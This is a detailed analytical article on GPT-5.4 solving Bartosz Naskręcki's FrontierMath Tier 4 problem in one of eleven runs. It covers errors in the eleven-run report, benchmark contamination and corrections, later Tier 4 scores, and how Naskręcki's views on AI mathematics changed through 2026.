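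Naskręcki uses the term "last-mile problem" for this pattern, in which the model finds the right framework but cannot complete the calculation. GPT-5.4 fully found S2 in seven of the eleven runs but S3 in only one, so its difficulty was concentrated in particular ideas and did not come only from the length of the argument. Some failures are still to be expected in any long argument. A model with a 71% chance of getting each of seven steps right, independently of the others, would get all seven right in about 9% of runs, roughly GPT-5.4's success rate.

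The marks are somewhat uncertain. Naskręcki doesn't explain what counts as partly finding a step, and outsiders cannot repeat the marking because the transcripts are secret. The seven steps are also those of his own solution, so a run that followed a different but valid route could have scored badly.

### The successful run

The report numbers the ten failures 1 to 10 and labels the success "Final". The runs were independent, although the label could suggest that GPT-5.4 worked its way towards the solution over eleven tries.

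In this run the model fully found all seven steps, including the cancellation, which it didn't fully work out in any other run. Garry's List quotes Naskręcki as saying that the model spotted a "very nice pattern" connecting the problem's arithmetic with its geometry, then used "one very nice summation trick" to avoid the most advanced mathematical machinery. The trick is probably the cancellation in S7 or something close to it, although he has not said so. It is also unclear how much of the pattern the model proved and how much it inferred from small cases.

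The eleven-run report states that the model got the correct answer through executable code rather than analytic derivation. This is misleading, because S3 and S7 are mathematical insights that running a program cannot supply. The model needed them to write the code, which then did the final arithmetic.

Even in the successful run, GPT-5.4 called its answer "our best guess" and wrote "I'm not fully confident". Naskręcki found similar doubts in all eleven transcripts, so the model's stated confidence didn't help identify the correct run.

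He gives four reasons for the doubts. Errors can build up over a long chain of reasoning, the model's reasoning becomes more compressed as its tokens run out, and small cases sometimes give odd results that undermine its confidence in its approach. The other reason, that the model could not run its code for the value in the question, is puzzling. Epoch AI sets the same 30-second limit for the programs a model runs while it works and for the function it submits. The successful function returned the right number when Epoch AI graded it, so it must have finished in time, and the model could presumably have run it beforehand. Perhaps the model had reached 660,000 tokens and had to submit at once, or perhaps it didn't try. Running the function would have shown only that it finished and returned an integer, so the model would still have had to judge whether its mathematics was right.

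This also weakens one of the report's two proposed remedies for the last-mile problem, which is to let the model execute code and see the results. GPT-5.4 could already do that, within the time limit. The other is to give the model earlier successful attempts. That might help with related problems, but a mathematician with an unsolved question has no successful attempt to provide.

### Errors in the eleven-run report

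Naskręcki produced the report with Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, from material about the runs that Epoch AI had given him. In a post reproduced by Garry's List, he called it a "semi-automatic summary" and a "very basic overview" of the data. Epoch AI approved it for publication after he removed the details of the solution. Many of the totals do not match the table of steps, so Epoch AI evidently did not check the arithmetic before approving it.

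According to the report, a run earns 1 point for each step it fully finds and 0.5 for each step it partly finds. Under this rule, the marks for each of the ten failed runs give a higher score than the one printed in the report.

| Run | Submission | Score from the marks | Printed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | estimate, 6.8% too high | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | zero | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | zero | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | code, wrong | 4 | 3 |
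| 5 | code, wrong | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | code, wrong | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | code, wrong | 4.5 | 4 |
| 8 | estimate, 6.5% too high | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | code, wrong | 5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | estimate, 6.4% too high | 1 | 0.5 |
| Final | code, correct | 7 | 7 |

The marks for the ten failed attempts add up to 29, a mean of 2.9 out of 7, but the printed mean is 2.2. Either someone added the marks up wrongly or the printed scores follow a stricter rule that the report doesn't mention. The runs are in the same order in both columns, so the difference doesn't change which attempts came closest. It does make the failures look worse than the marks imply, with an average of 31% of the solution instead of 41%.

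Three of the report's averages are also wrong, even if one accepts its printed scores. The report gives the six code submissions a mean score of 3.4, but that is the mean of the five that failed. The mean of all six is 4.0. The two runs that ended in zero have a printed mean of 0.5, but their printed scores of 0.5 and 2.5 average 1.5. The printed mean of 0.6 for all runs without code omits run 3, and the correct mean is 1.0.

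The report uses these figures to claim that runs with code scored 5.7 times as high as runs without. That ratio comes from dividing 3.4 by 0.6, which leaves out the best run with code and the best run without. With those runs included, the ratio is 4.0 on the printed scores and about 2.9 on the marks. Runs with code still did clearly better, but eleven runs cannot establish the report's suggestion that writing code forces a model to reason more rigorously. The influence could easily go the other way, since a model that has not understood most of the structure has nothing to program and can only guess.

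The report's weakest conclusion is that "depth beats breadth". It says that runs 2, 8 and 10 explored many strategies superficially, while runs 4, 5, 7 and 9 pursued two or three in depth. But its own table lists only one or two strategies for each run in the first group, an average of 1.7 (the report prints 1.3). The second group averaged 2.8, and the successful run used three. By these counts, the better runs tried more strategies. They may also have pursued them further, but the counts do not measure that. The report also says that the three best failures each used at least three strategies, although its table lists only two for run 7.

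The report puts each run at about 100,000 reasoning tokens or more, which makes at least 1.1 million for all eleven. Naskręcki gave a much higher estimate elsewhere, which Garry's List reports as between 5 and 15 million, or roughly 450,000 to 1.4 million per run. The lower end of his estimate is possible, but Epoch AI's limit of one million tokens per run rules out any total above 11 million. The forced submission at 660,000 tokens also makes a total much above 7.3 million unlikely. The report's figure of 100,000 equals the limit that Epoch AI used until November 2025, so it may come from the old rules. The two estimates may also count different things, since Epoch AI's limit includes a model's input as well as its reasoning.

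In the same post, Naskręcki wrote that the model had internet access. But Epoch AI's test offered no web search, and his own report mentions only code execution. He may have been thinking of what such models can do in ordinary use.

None of these errors affects the central result. Epoch AI confirms in its own account that GPT-5.4 solved the problem, and checking a submitted number against his answer did not require anyone to mark the steps. The partial scores and the conclusions drawn from them are less reliable.

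### What one success in eleven supports

One success in eleven runs is a rate of 9.1%, but with so few runs the exact 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.2% to about 41%. The lower end is the success rate p at which eleven runs would produce at least one success only 2.5% of the time, so that 1 − (1 − p)¹¹ = 0.025. The upper end is the rate at which eleven runs would produce at most one success only 2.5% of the time, so that (1 − p)¹¹ + 11p(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025.

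The result is therefore compatible with success rates as low as one in several hundred attempts and as high as two in five. To have a 95% chance of at least one correct solution, a user would need about 1,300 runs at the lower rate, 32 at a rate of 9.1%, and six at the higher rate.

How the problem came to public attention also pushes the estimate upwards. Naskręcki's was one of 48 problems in the ten additional runs, and people took an interest in it because the model solved it in one of them. A problem selected in this way must have at least one success, so its observed rate over eleven runs cannot be lower than 9.1%, however small the model's real chance was. If 30 problems each had a 1% chance of being solved in any one run, the model would be expected to solve about three of them at least once in ten runs, and those three would appear to have a success rate of about 10%. Naskręcki's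 problem may have been such a case, and GPT-5.4's real success rate on it could well have been below 9%.

It is uncertain how often the model could solve the problem. But its success is very unlikely to have been a lucky guess, because the answer was a large exact integer and the model's estimates were off by more than 6%.

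## Whether the result stood up

GPT-5.4 submitted the right number, but there were reasons to question how significant its success was. OpenAI had access to more than half of the private Tier 4 problems, Epoch AI later corrected or removed 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the model had failed in ten of its eleven runs.

### OpenAI's access to Tier 4

When Epoch AI published GPT-5.4's scores, it disclosed that OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI holds out the other 20. On the easier tiers, OpenAI has all 290 private problems and the solutions to all but 53.

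If OpenAI had trained GPT-5.4 on the problems it has, one would expect the model to do better on those than on the held-out ones. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse, solving 7 of the 28 problems OpenAI has (25%) and 11 of the 20 held-out ones (55%). Epoch AI says the difference is not statistically significant. If the 18 solved problems were scattered at random over the 48, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. On Tiers 1 to 3, the model did better on the problems for which OpenAI had the solutions, 52% against 42%, but that gap could also easily be chance.

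OpenAI's earlier models had also done better on the held-out part of Tier 4. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that in January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to and 10 of the 20 held-out ones. It concludes that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no sign that the model had learned the test itself. Of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro had solved by October 2025, five were held out. These results are not independent, because later models mostly solved the same problems as earlier ones. The held-out problems may also be easier. If so, the comparison is a weak test, because access could have raised the models' scores on the other 28 and they could still have done better on the held-out 20.

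Garry's List states that Naskręcki's problem was held out, but no confirmation from Epoch AI or Naskręcki has turned up, and Epoch AI's announcement doesn't mention which set the problem belongs to. Naskręcki wrote that it would stay in the benchmark with "the other 47 undisclosed problems", but that describes every private problem, including the 28 that OpenAI has. Garry's List may have misunderstood him. Without further information, the chance that a given Tier 4 problem is held out is 20 in 48, or 42%.

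OpenAI still receives the text of a held-out problem, though not the solution, when its models are tested on it. To test GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. It took more care with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it ran on another company's servers for data security.

The failed runs are better evidence than the comparison of scores on whether GPT-5.4 had memorised Naskręcki's solution. A model that had memorised it would probably have recalled it more than once in eleven attempts. GPT-5.4 missed the final cancellation in most of its runs, although the written solution contains it. So it had probably not memorised the solution, whether or not OpenAI had a copy. The runs can't rule out a weaker influence, such as training that made the model slightly more likely to produce the right idea.

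Changing the question is a stricter check because a memorised answer to the original would no longer work. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem by the topologist Joel Hass, Hass suggested a harder version, which the model also solved. Epoch AI has not reported a similar trial with Naskręcki's problem.

A model can also take a shortcut that has nothing to do with OpenAI's access. In March, GPT-5.4 Pro solved another previously unsolved Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. This probably didn't happen with Naskręcki's problem, because he never published the underlying result and the standard test offers no web search. He also read the successful solution, and Garry's List quotes him as saying, "This isn't a bad hack." No other mathematician outside Epoch AI is known to have reviewed the solution.

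### Errors in the benchmark

Epoch AI found the first faults in Tier 4 in January 2026. Its grading program had rejected correct answers to one problem, and the text of another was wrong. It also found a mistake in one of the public sample problems from the easier tiers. Several models had answered 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the question as written, but the author had meant to ask something else.

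A much larger review followed that spring. henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, that OpenAI had found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked the problems one by one. On 11 May Epoch AI announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark, and that it believed most of the flags were valid.

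The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed 5, and corrected 12 in Tier 4 and removed 7. The changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems (42%), including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4 (38%). Two of the 43 remaining Tier 4 problems are public, so Tier 4 scores on the new version are normally based on the other 41.

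Errors like these usually make models score lower than they should. When the answer on file is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no points, and a model that makes a mistake gets credit only if the problem's author made the same mistake. If all the faults in Tier 4 were serious, only about 30 of the 48 private problems could be solved as graded in March 2026, by which time models had solved 20 of the 48 at least once. But some of the corrections may have been minor, and Epoch AI does not break them down by severity.

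Epoch AI doesn't name the problems it corrected or removed, and Naskręcki is not known to have said whether his was among them. In March, three months before the revision, he said his problem would stay in the benchmark. For a private Tier 4 problem picked at random, the chance of removal was 7 in 48, about 15%, and the chance of correction was at most 25%.

Naskręcki's problem was probably less likely than most to have a wrong answer, because GPT-5.4 reached the same one. If his answer was wrong, the model must have made an equivalent mistake to get the same large integer. Naskręcki also judged that the successful run found all seven steps of his solution. The match is good evidence only if the model hadn't memorised his answer, and the ten failures make memorisation unlikely. Epoch AI may still have reworded an unclear sentence in the problem without changing the answer.

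### Tier 4 scores on the old and new versions

Naskręcki predicted in March that rare early successes like this one would be followed by reliable ones. The Tier 4 scores since then provide a rough test of this prediction, if the benchmark's two versions are treated separately.

| Version | Tested | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 48 problems | July 2025 | best model at launch | about 5% |
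| Old | October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| Old | January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% |
| Old | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| New, 41 problems | June 2026 | GPT-5 Pro, second test | 19.5% |
| New | June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | about 75% |
| New | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% |
| New | August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |
| New | September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% |
| New | September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% |

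The scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, which credits Epoch AI.

The rise from 38% in March to 88% in June exaggerates the models' progress, because the corrections alone would have raised the scores. If GPT-5.4 Pro had failed on all 19 faulty problems but could solve all twelve corrected ones, it would have scored 30 out of 41, or 73%, on the new version without any improvement. That is the highest score the revision alone could have produced, apart from chance differences between runs. Claude Fable 5 scored well above that, so part of the increase was real. The revision mattered less for a weaker model, GPT-5 Pro, which solved six problems on the old version and eight on the new one.

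Claude Fable 5's score is also relevant to the doubt about OpenAI's access. Its developer, Anthropic, has no access to the private problems because Epoch AI's arrangement with OpenAI is exclusive. A model could therefore solve nearly all of Tier 4 without its developer having the solutions.

Epoch AI measured the perfect score itself. The website LLM Reference, which copied the score from Epoch AI's data file, lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 100% in a run that began on 29 September 2026. In *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, OpenAI presents the model as cheaper than GPT-6 Astra and nearly as good at coding, computer use and professional work. OpenAI reports a Tier 4 score of 98% for Astra in *GPT-6 Astra*, in line with Epoch AI's 97.6%, or 40 of 41 problems.

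Some of the September runs may have covered only 40 problems. Epoch AI's data list Claude Opus 5.5 at 95.0% and another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, at 90.0%. These scores match 38 and 36 out of 40, but no whole number out of 41 rounds to either. GPT-6.1 Sol's 100% could likewise mean 40 out of 40. If Naskręcki's problem is still in the set, GPT-6.1 Sol therefore almost certainly solved it, and did so in a single run.

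### From rare successes to reliable ones

Naskręcki's prediction requires that models come to reliably solve the same problems they once solved only rarely, which rising scores alone don't confirm. The results from January 2026 are more direct evidence. Before Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro, models had solved 13 of the 48 problems at least once. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 in one run, but only 4 of the other 35. Even a single earlier success by any model was therefore a good sign that the next strong model would solve the problem. Naskręcki made his prediction two months after these results, so they don't test it as a forecast.

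GPT-6.1 Sol's perfect score came after the prediction and supports it. A model with an average success rate of 91% on these problems would solve all 41 in one run only about 2% of the time, so GPT-6.1 Sol's real average is probably higher. It could still be less reliable on a particular problem. But if it solved Naskręcki's problem only once in eleven attempts, as GPT-5.4 did, its chance of a perfect score would have been at most 9%. If his problem is still in the set, it has almost certainly become easier for the best models.

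The prediction doesn't hold for every developer's newer models. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 17.1% on the new version in September 2026, less than Grok 4.6 scored in August and slightly less than GPT-5 Pro, which was almost a year old. Mistral Large 4 scored 26.8% in October. The models that solved nearly everything came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

For at least one author, the solutions also came closer to what the problems were meant to test. Jay Pantone, who works on counting problems at Marquette University, found in January that models had solved two of his Tier 4 problems with valid numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved another of his, the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved. According to henry, Pantone said this solution was quite close to his own. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it was too easy to be useful for comparing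 the best models.

AI models have since occasionally solved harder problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for which a model must write a proof or disproof in Lean. In the standard test, with one attempt and a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Counting all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once.

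| Erdős problem | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |

If Naskręcki is right, later models should solve problems 548 and 571 consistently. But Epoch AI has published summaries of all five solutions, so a later model may have learned from them in training. That will be harder to rule out for these problems than it was for his.

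## What he said in March 2026 and what he changed his mind about

Naskręcki first reacted to GPT-5.4's success in a short post on X on 5 March 2026, which Epoch AI included in its announcement of the model's scores. NDTV embedded the post with its date, and Garry's List reproduces its text and a longer follow-up. His shorter remarks from that week come only from Garry's List, which quotes them without dates. He was enthusiastic in the first post and didn't mention the ten failed runs, which he discussed at length in the more cautious follow-up.

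### The post of 5 March

The post begins "It finally happened". Naskręcki wrote that he had "felt this coming" while testing new models over the previous few weeks, but he didn't name those models or say whether he had tried his own problem on them. His change of view was therefore less sudden than it looked, and it rested partly on experience that nobody else can examine.

Naskręcki was "deeply impressed" by GPT-5.4's solution, which he called "very nice, clean" and said "feels almost human". Mathematicians call an argument "nice" or "clean" when it reaches its result through a good idea and little wasted calculation. In the summer of 2025 he had complained that Grok 4 searched without a strategy and left gaps in its proofs, so his praise for GPT-5.4's style was as much of a change as his acknowledgement that its answer was right. He was presumably praising the line of argument rather than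 the raw record of the run. According to his eleven-run report, the transcripts of the ten failed attempts are between 1,909 and 3,235 lines long, and he later wrote that even the successful solution needed proper mathematical typesetting to be truly readable.

He found it "eerie" to watch an algorithm solve a problem he had worked towards for so long, "but at least" he now had a model that "understands my idea on par with the top experts in the field". The words "at least" suggest he also felt some loss.

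This sentence about understanding is the one that most directly contradicts his July statement that AI "does not understand deep mathematics". But the new claim is narrower, since it concerns one idea of his and not mathematics as a whole. The comparison with top experts is also a guess, because few of them can have had the chance to understand his idea. He never published the result behind the problem, and there is no record of another mathematician attempting it.

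He ended by announcing that "my singularity has just happened". In discussions of AI, the singularity is a hypothetical moment when machines overtake human intelligence and progress becomes too fast for people to follow. Elon Musk had posted on 4 January 2026 that "We have entered the Singularity", in reply to an engineer who described how much coding he had done over the holidays. Naskręcki made a smaller claim, about a personal singularity, and explained that he was now working "on a completely new level".

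He may also have intended "singularity" as a pun. In geometry, a singularity is a point where a curve stops being smooth, for example where it comes to a sharp tip or crosses itself. The curve continues past it, which would fit his closing words about "life on the other side" and heading "off to infinity". Garry's List calls Musk's singularity a billboard and Naskręcki's a lab result, but the only such result was that a model had solved one problem, and nobody had measured the change in how he worked.

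### What the comparison with move 37 claims

Naskręcki also called the solution "my personal move 37 or more". Move 37 comes from a match of the board game Go between AlphaGo, a program made by DeepMind, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo won four of the five games, losing only the fourth, in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, according to the encyclopedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where strong players would normally have played closer to the edge. Some commentators thought at first that it was a mistake, but the stone later proved useful and AlphaGo won the game. DeepMind said AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in ten thousand.

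The move became the standard example of a machine being inventive. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Demis Hassabis calls it a "single creative play" and a sign that AI was ready for real scientific problems. He runs Google DeepMind, so he has an interest in the claim. The article appeared on 10 March 2026, ten years to the day after the second game and five days after Naskręcki's post.

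Lee (2024), AlphaGo's opponent, argues in *8 years later* that the program had to be "creative, not just calculative" because Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to examine them all. His contrast is very close to the one in the calculator remark. The size of the game shows that the program must choose which positions to examine, but people can disagree about whether choosing well amounts to creativity. Similarly, brute force worked on Naskręcki's problem only for small values of the parameter, so the model needed an idea to get further. That doesn't settle how original the idea was.

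The comparison with Move 37 fits poorly in some respects. Move 37 became famous because hardly any human would have played it, whereas Naskręcki praised GPT-5.4's solution for seeming almost human. AlphaGo won four games out of five, while GPT-5.4 failed in ten runs out of eleven. Anyone can replay the Go game, and Lee writes that players around the world have used AlphaGo to look for new moves and strategies. No one can study GPT-5.4's solution that way while the problem stays secret.

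Garry's List interprets the comparison to mean that the model found something of mathematical interest in its own right, as AlphaGo did in Go. There is little evidence for this. Naskręcki had proved the underlying result about eight years earlier, and by his own marking the successful run contained all seven steps of his solution. The best candidate for something new is the summation trick, which he said let the model avoid the most advanced machinery. It is odd that the run earned full marks for every step if it avoided that machinery. Perhaps he gave full marks for recognising a structure, even if the model didn't develop the theory behind it.

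The word "personal" suggests that Naskręcki meant something more modest. Lee had watched a machine make the kind of move he associated with human creativity, and Naskręcki had now had a similar experience in his own speciality. If he meant this, he was describing how the solution affected him and making no claim about its importance to mathematics.

### The follow-up posts

Naskręcki wrote the longer post because readers had asked about the eleven attempts. He was struck that GPT-5.4 tried slightly different tactics each time but reached the critical conclusion only once. He took this as a sign of "how fragile the reasoning of LLMs [large language models] still is". He wrote that a solution to a very complicated problem might mark "merely the frontier of current progress" rather than an ability the model has in every run.

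He nevertheless thought the success important because, in his experience, such "early birds" were followed by "a radical change in quality" in later models. Epoch AI had used a similar idea in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, which treated the problems that any model had solved at least once as a guide to what models would soon solve reliably. The runs of all available models together had solved 57% of the benchmark. In 32 runs of GPT-5 alone, the share of problems solved at least once grew more and more slowly and seemed to level off below 50%.

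GPT-5's gains from repeated runs levelled off before it had solved almost everything. GPT-5.4 solved Naskręcki's problem in only one of eleven runs, but no earlier model had solved it. Its success is therefore some evidence of a new ability rather than just the result of more attempts, though one success is thin evidence.

He still thought highly of the solution, calling it "good mathematics written in a nice way" and, apart from the typesetting it still needed, "ultimately the work of the machine". He denied that it was a bad hack, meaning a trick that produces the right number while bypassing the mathematics. But he added that "a huge pool of questions and ideas" remained out of reach for current models and that nobody knew how their abilities would grow.

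He also said it felt "amazing" to work with the models "on par but being the leader of ideas". According to Garry's List, on the day GPT-5.4 solved his problem, he used it on another idea he had been developing, and it found a counterexample that might have taken him months to find. He said colleagues at his faculty were exchanging tips on using OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude for research and teaching.

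The counterexample is in one way stronger evidence than the benchmark problem, because Naskręcki didn't already know the answer. It also shows how an unreliable model can be useful. A mathematician can usually check a proposed counterexample directly, without trusting the reasoning that led to it, so a wrong suggestion does little harm. A failure to find one is much less informative, since the model may have missed it. Naskręcki has not said what the idea was, so outsiders can't judge how hard the counterexample was to find.

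### Summer 2025 and March 2026 compared

His July statement covers only understanding and the mathematician's role. For the other two subjects, the best comparisons are his comments on Grok 4 from the same summer and the forecast he gave Science in Poland in August.

| Subject | Summer 2025 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | AI "does not understand deep mathematics" | GPT-5.4 understands his idea as well as top experts do | Reversed |
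| Reliability | Grok 4's reasoning was "full of gaps" | The reasoning of language models is still fragile | Still doubted |
| The mathematician's role | Machines cannot replace mathematicians' skills; new ideas may be the last human domain | He works with models as equals but leads on ideas | Kept, but redefined |
| Pace | AI will solve most of Tier 4 in two to three years | Progress is far beyond what he expected in 2025 | Revised upward |

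He only partly reversed his view of understanding. In August he had said that AI combined existing knowledge brilliantly but could not create new concepts. He did not withdraw this claim in his March posts, and he still kept the lead on ideas for himself.

His doubts about reliability changed. With Grok 4 he had worried about proofs that looked convincing but were wrong, whereas with GPT-5.4 he worried mainly that a good argument might appear in one run and not in the next. A user can address that by running the model again, provided they can recognise the good run without relying on the model's stated confidence.

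In March Naskręcki still thought mathematicians were needed, but his reason had changed. In July he had said that their skills could not be replaced, and he made no exception for calculation or for working out the details of a proof. By March he was content to share most of that work with a model. He kept for himself the job of deciding which ideas to pursue, much as he had predicted in August. Even in that he had help, since the model had just shown him that one of his ideas was wrong.

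He revised his view of how fast AI was progressing because of the models' scores. The best model solved about three of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in July 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 in March 2026. At that rate, a model would solve more than half by about July 2026, a year before the earliest date in his August forecast.

### Whether the evidence justified the reversal

Epoch AI's grading established only that GPT-5.4's numerical answer matched Naskręcki's. He also judged that the solution was clean, that it was good mathematics and that it showed understanding, but he based those judgements on his own reading of a text that outsiders can't see.

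Naskręcki was well placed to read the solution because he knew where the difficulties lay, having put some of them there himself, and could tell whether the model had found the cancellation or avoided the need for it. Another specialist might have needed weeks to be able to do the same. But because he already knew how the argument should go, he could have filled in a missing step without noticing. His marks record whether the model found each step, not whether it proved it. In the March posts he called the text a solution and good mathematics, but not a proof.

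He also had reasons to praise GPT-5.4 generously. Praising the model indirectly praised his own problem, and calling the result a personal singularity made a better post than calling it a lucky run. But he had compared AI to a calculator only eight months before, so praising it meant correcting himself in public, which few people enjoy.

Other Tier 4 authors have reviewed solutions to their own problems and criticised some correct ones. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that the number theorist Dan Romik was impressed by a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro. Ken Ono reviewed the solution to his problem favourably overall but found the written explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. Jay Pantone's remark about unintended shortcuts comes from the same announcement. These reviews make Naskręcki's praise more credible, because they suggest that authors can tell a good solution from a merely correct one.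 Ono's reservation also shows that a model can solve a hard problem in number theory without properly justifying its argument.

Epoch AI quotes another author, who thought models kept failing on his problem because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it, when the truth was more subtle. The false assumption led to a wrong answer, so the grader caught it. A model that makes an unproved assumption that happens to be true gets full marks. This could have happened with Naskręcki's problem too, since GPT-5.4 gave its answer as a best guess.

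Even so, he had good reason to give up the calculator comparison. "AI does not understand deep mathematics" is a general claim, so one convincing counterexample counts against it however many other attempts fail. In the successful run, GPT-5.4 found all the main ideas of his solution, including the final cancellation. That is more than advanced calculation, even if the model left some steps unproved, since mathematicians often see a pattern before they can prove it. His July remark also needed less evidence to overturn than a well-supported view would have, because he had based it on test scores that couldn't show why the models failed.

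The evidence for understanding "on par with the top experts" is much weaker. An expert who has understood an idea can normally use it again the next day, but GPT-5.4 missed the full cancellation in all ten of its other runs. Naskręcki's report describes "a qualitative barrier the model rarely crosses fully" between surface-level analysis and deep structural insight, which, for most of the runs, is close to what he said in July. He produced the report with Claude Code, so the phrase may not be his own. The report also concludes that the model fails to discover the cancellation independently, which the successful run contradicts.

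Arguably, the comparison with an expert is unfair. A person remembers yesterday's insight, while each run starts from nothing, so the failures don't show that the model lacked understanding in the run where it succeeded. On this view, GPT-5.4 understood the idea once but had to find it again in every new run. That would justify what Naskręcki said about the solution, but not calling the model a tool that has an expert's understanding, because a user can't count on getting it. Naskręcki (2026) later distinguished results from understanding in *Will AI replace our minds?*, a talk he gave in Warsaw in June, where he said that a correct answer does not establish whether a model has human intuition.

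Outsiders got better evidence later in March. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved none of Epoch AI's unanswered research questions in the first test, but two users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, then got it to solve one. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 (xhigh), the version that had solved Naskręcki's problem, could also solve this one at least some of the time, as could models from Google and Anthropic. Epoch AI rates the problem only "moderately interesting", but nobody had a solution on file beforehand. Epoch AI also published the full transcript, so any mathematician can check the argument. This evidence came too late to justify what Naskręcki wrote on 5 March, but it reduces the likelihood that a fluke had misled him.

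## What he has said since April 2026

In March 2026 Naskręcki wrote about how well a model had understood his idea. By autumn he was more concerned with whether people would understand the mathematics that models produce. No public statement by him from April is known. He gave talks and taught from May to July, commented on OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and responded to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

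### Talks in May and June

On 28 May Naskręcki gave an online talk for AI Safety Poland, a group concerned with the risks of AI. He reused the abstract of his February lecture, so the abstract is little evidence of what he thought after March.

Naskręcki gave a talk in Warsaw on 8 June. The slides include rules for using AI at school, so his audience probably included pupils and teachers. He advised them to leave calculations, drafts and tests to AI but to keep "responsibility for understanding, verification, and choice". He thought models were good at combining known techniques and at searching quickly for examples and counterexamples, but he said that a model could not reliably judge whether its own proposal was new, important and correct. He had said much the same in August 2025, so GPT-5.4's success had not changed his mind on that point.

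One of his examples shows that a number can pass a test for primality without being prime. If p is an odd prime, then 2ᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. The number 341 = 11 × 31 is not prime, but it passes this test because 2¹⁰ = 1024 = 3 × 341 + 1, so 2³⁴⁰ = (2¹⁰)³⁴ also leaves remainder 1 when divided by 341.

Another example shows the difference between finding a fact and explaining it. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, and a short program finds that it fails at n = 40. The program's result applies only to this formula, but algebra explains the failure for every formula n² + n + c, because substituting n = c − 1 gives c², which is never prime.

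### What Lean does not check

In July Naskręcki taught a short course in Hanoi. His notes for one lecture, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (2026), contain his most careful account of machine-checked proof. Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that checks whether a proof establishes a given formal statement. However unreliable the AI model that wrote the proof is, the kernel rejects any faulty step. But the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

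He illustrates this with what he calls "a compiling lie". Suppose someone wants to prove that every prime greater than 2 is odd, but writes a theorem in Lean about a number p that is prime and equal to 4. Lean accepts the proof that p is odd. No such number exists, so the theorem is true but doesn't prove that any prime is odd.

Definitions can cause subtler trouble. Lean's mathematical library sets the logarithm of 0 to 0 so that the function always has a value. For positive x, the square root of x equals exp(½ log x). At x = 0, this formula gives exp(0) = 1 in Lean, although the square root of 0 is 0. Someone checking a formal statement therefore has to know how the library defines its terms.

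The notes also describe a project he led. Odrzywołek's *All elementary functions from a single binary operator* (2026) shows how to build the functions of a scientific calculator from the number 1 and one operation, eml(x, y) = exp(x) − log(y). For example, eml(1, 1) = e. The logarithm takes three steps. First, eml(1, z) = e − log z. Next, eml(e − log z, 1) = exp(e − log z). Finally, eml(1, exp(e − log z)) = e − (e − log z) = log z. Naskręcki's team of AI systems wrote constructions of this kind in Lean for all 36 of the paper's basic functions, constants and operations.

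He divided the work among several systems. Aristotle, Harmonic's proof-writing system, completed 84 of the 88 pieces it received. Claude coordinated the work, and OpenAI's Codex translated the Lean code back into ordinary language to compare its meaning with the paper's. The human's job was to decide what to prove and what to accept ("scope, taste, commit authority"), not to write Lean proofs by hand.

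In March he had said that he worked with models as equals but led on ideas. The project fits this only loosely. Naskręcki chose the goal, but some of the ideas for reaching it came from GPT Pro, another OpenAI model. It suggested the overall design of the program that builds the constructions, and a way of handling the tangent function that got round a problem that had held up the work for days.

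The same notes call FrontierMath "far from saturated", but the June scores had already made that description out of date for its hardest tier. Naskręcki warns students to put a date on any claim about benchmarks because the scores change every month.

### The Navier–Stokes solution

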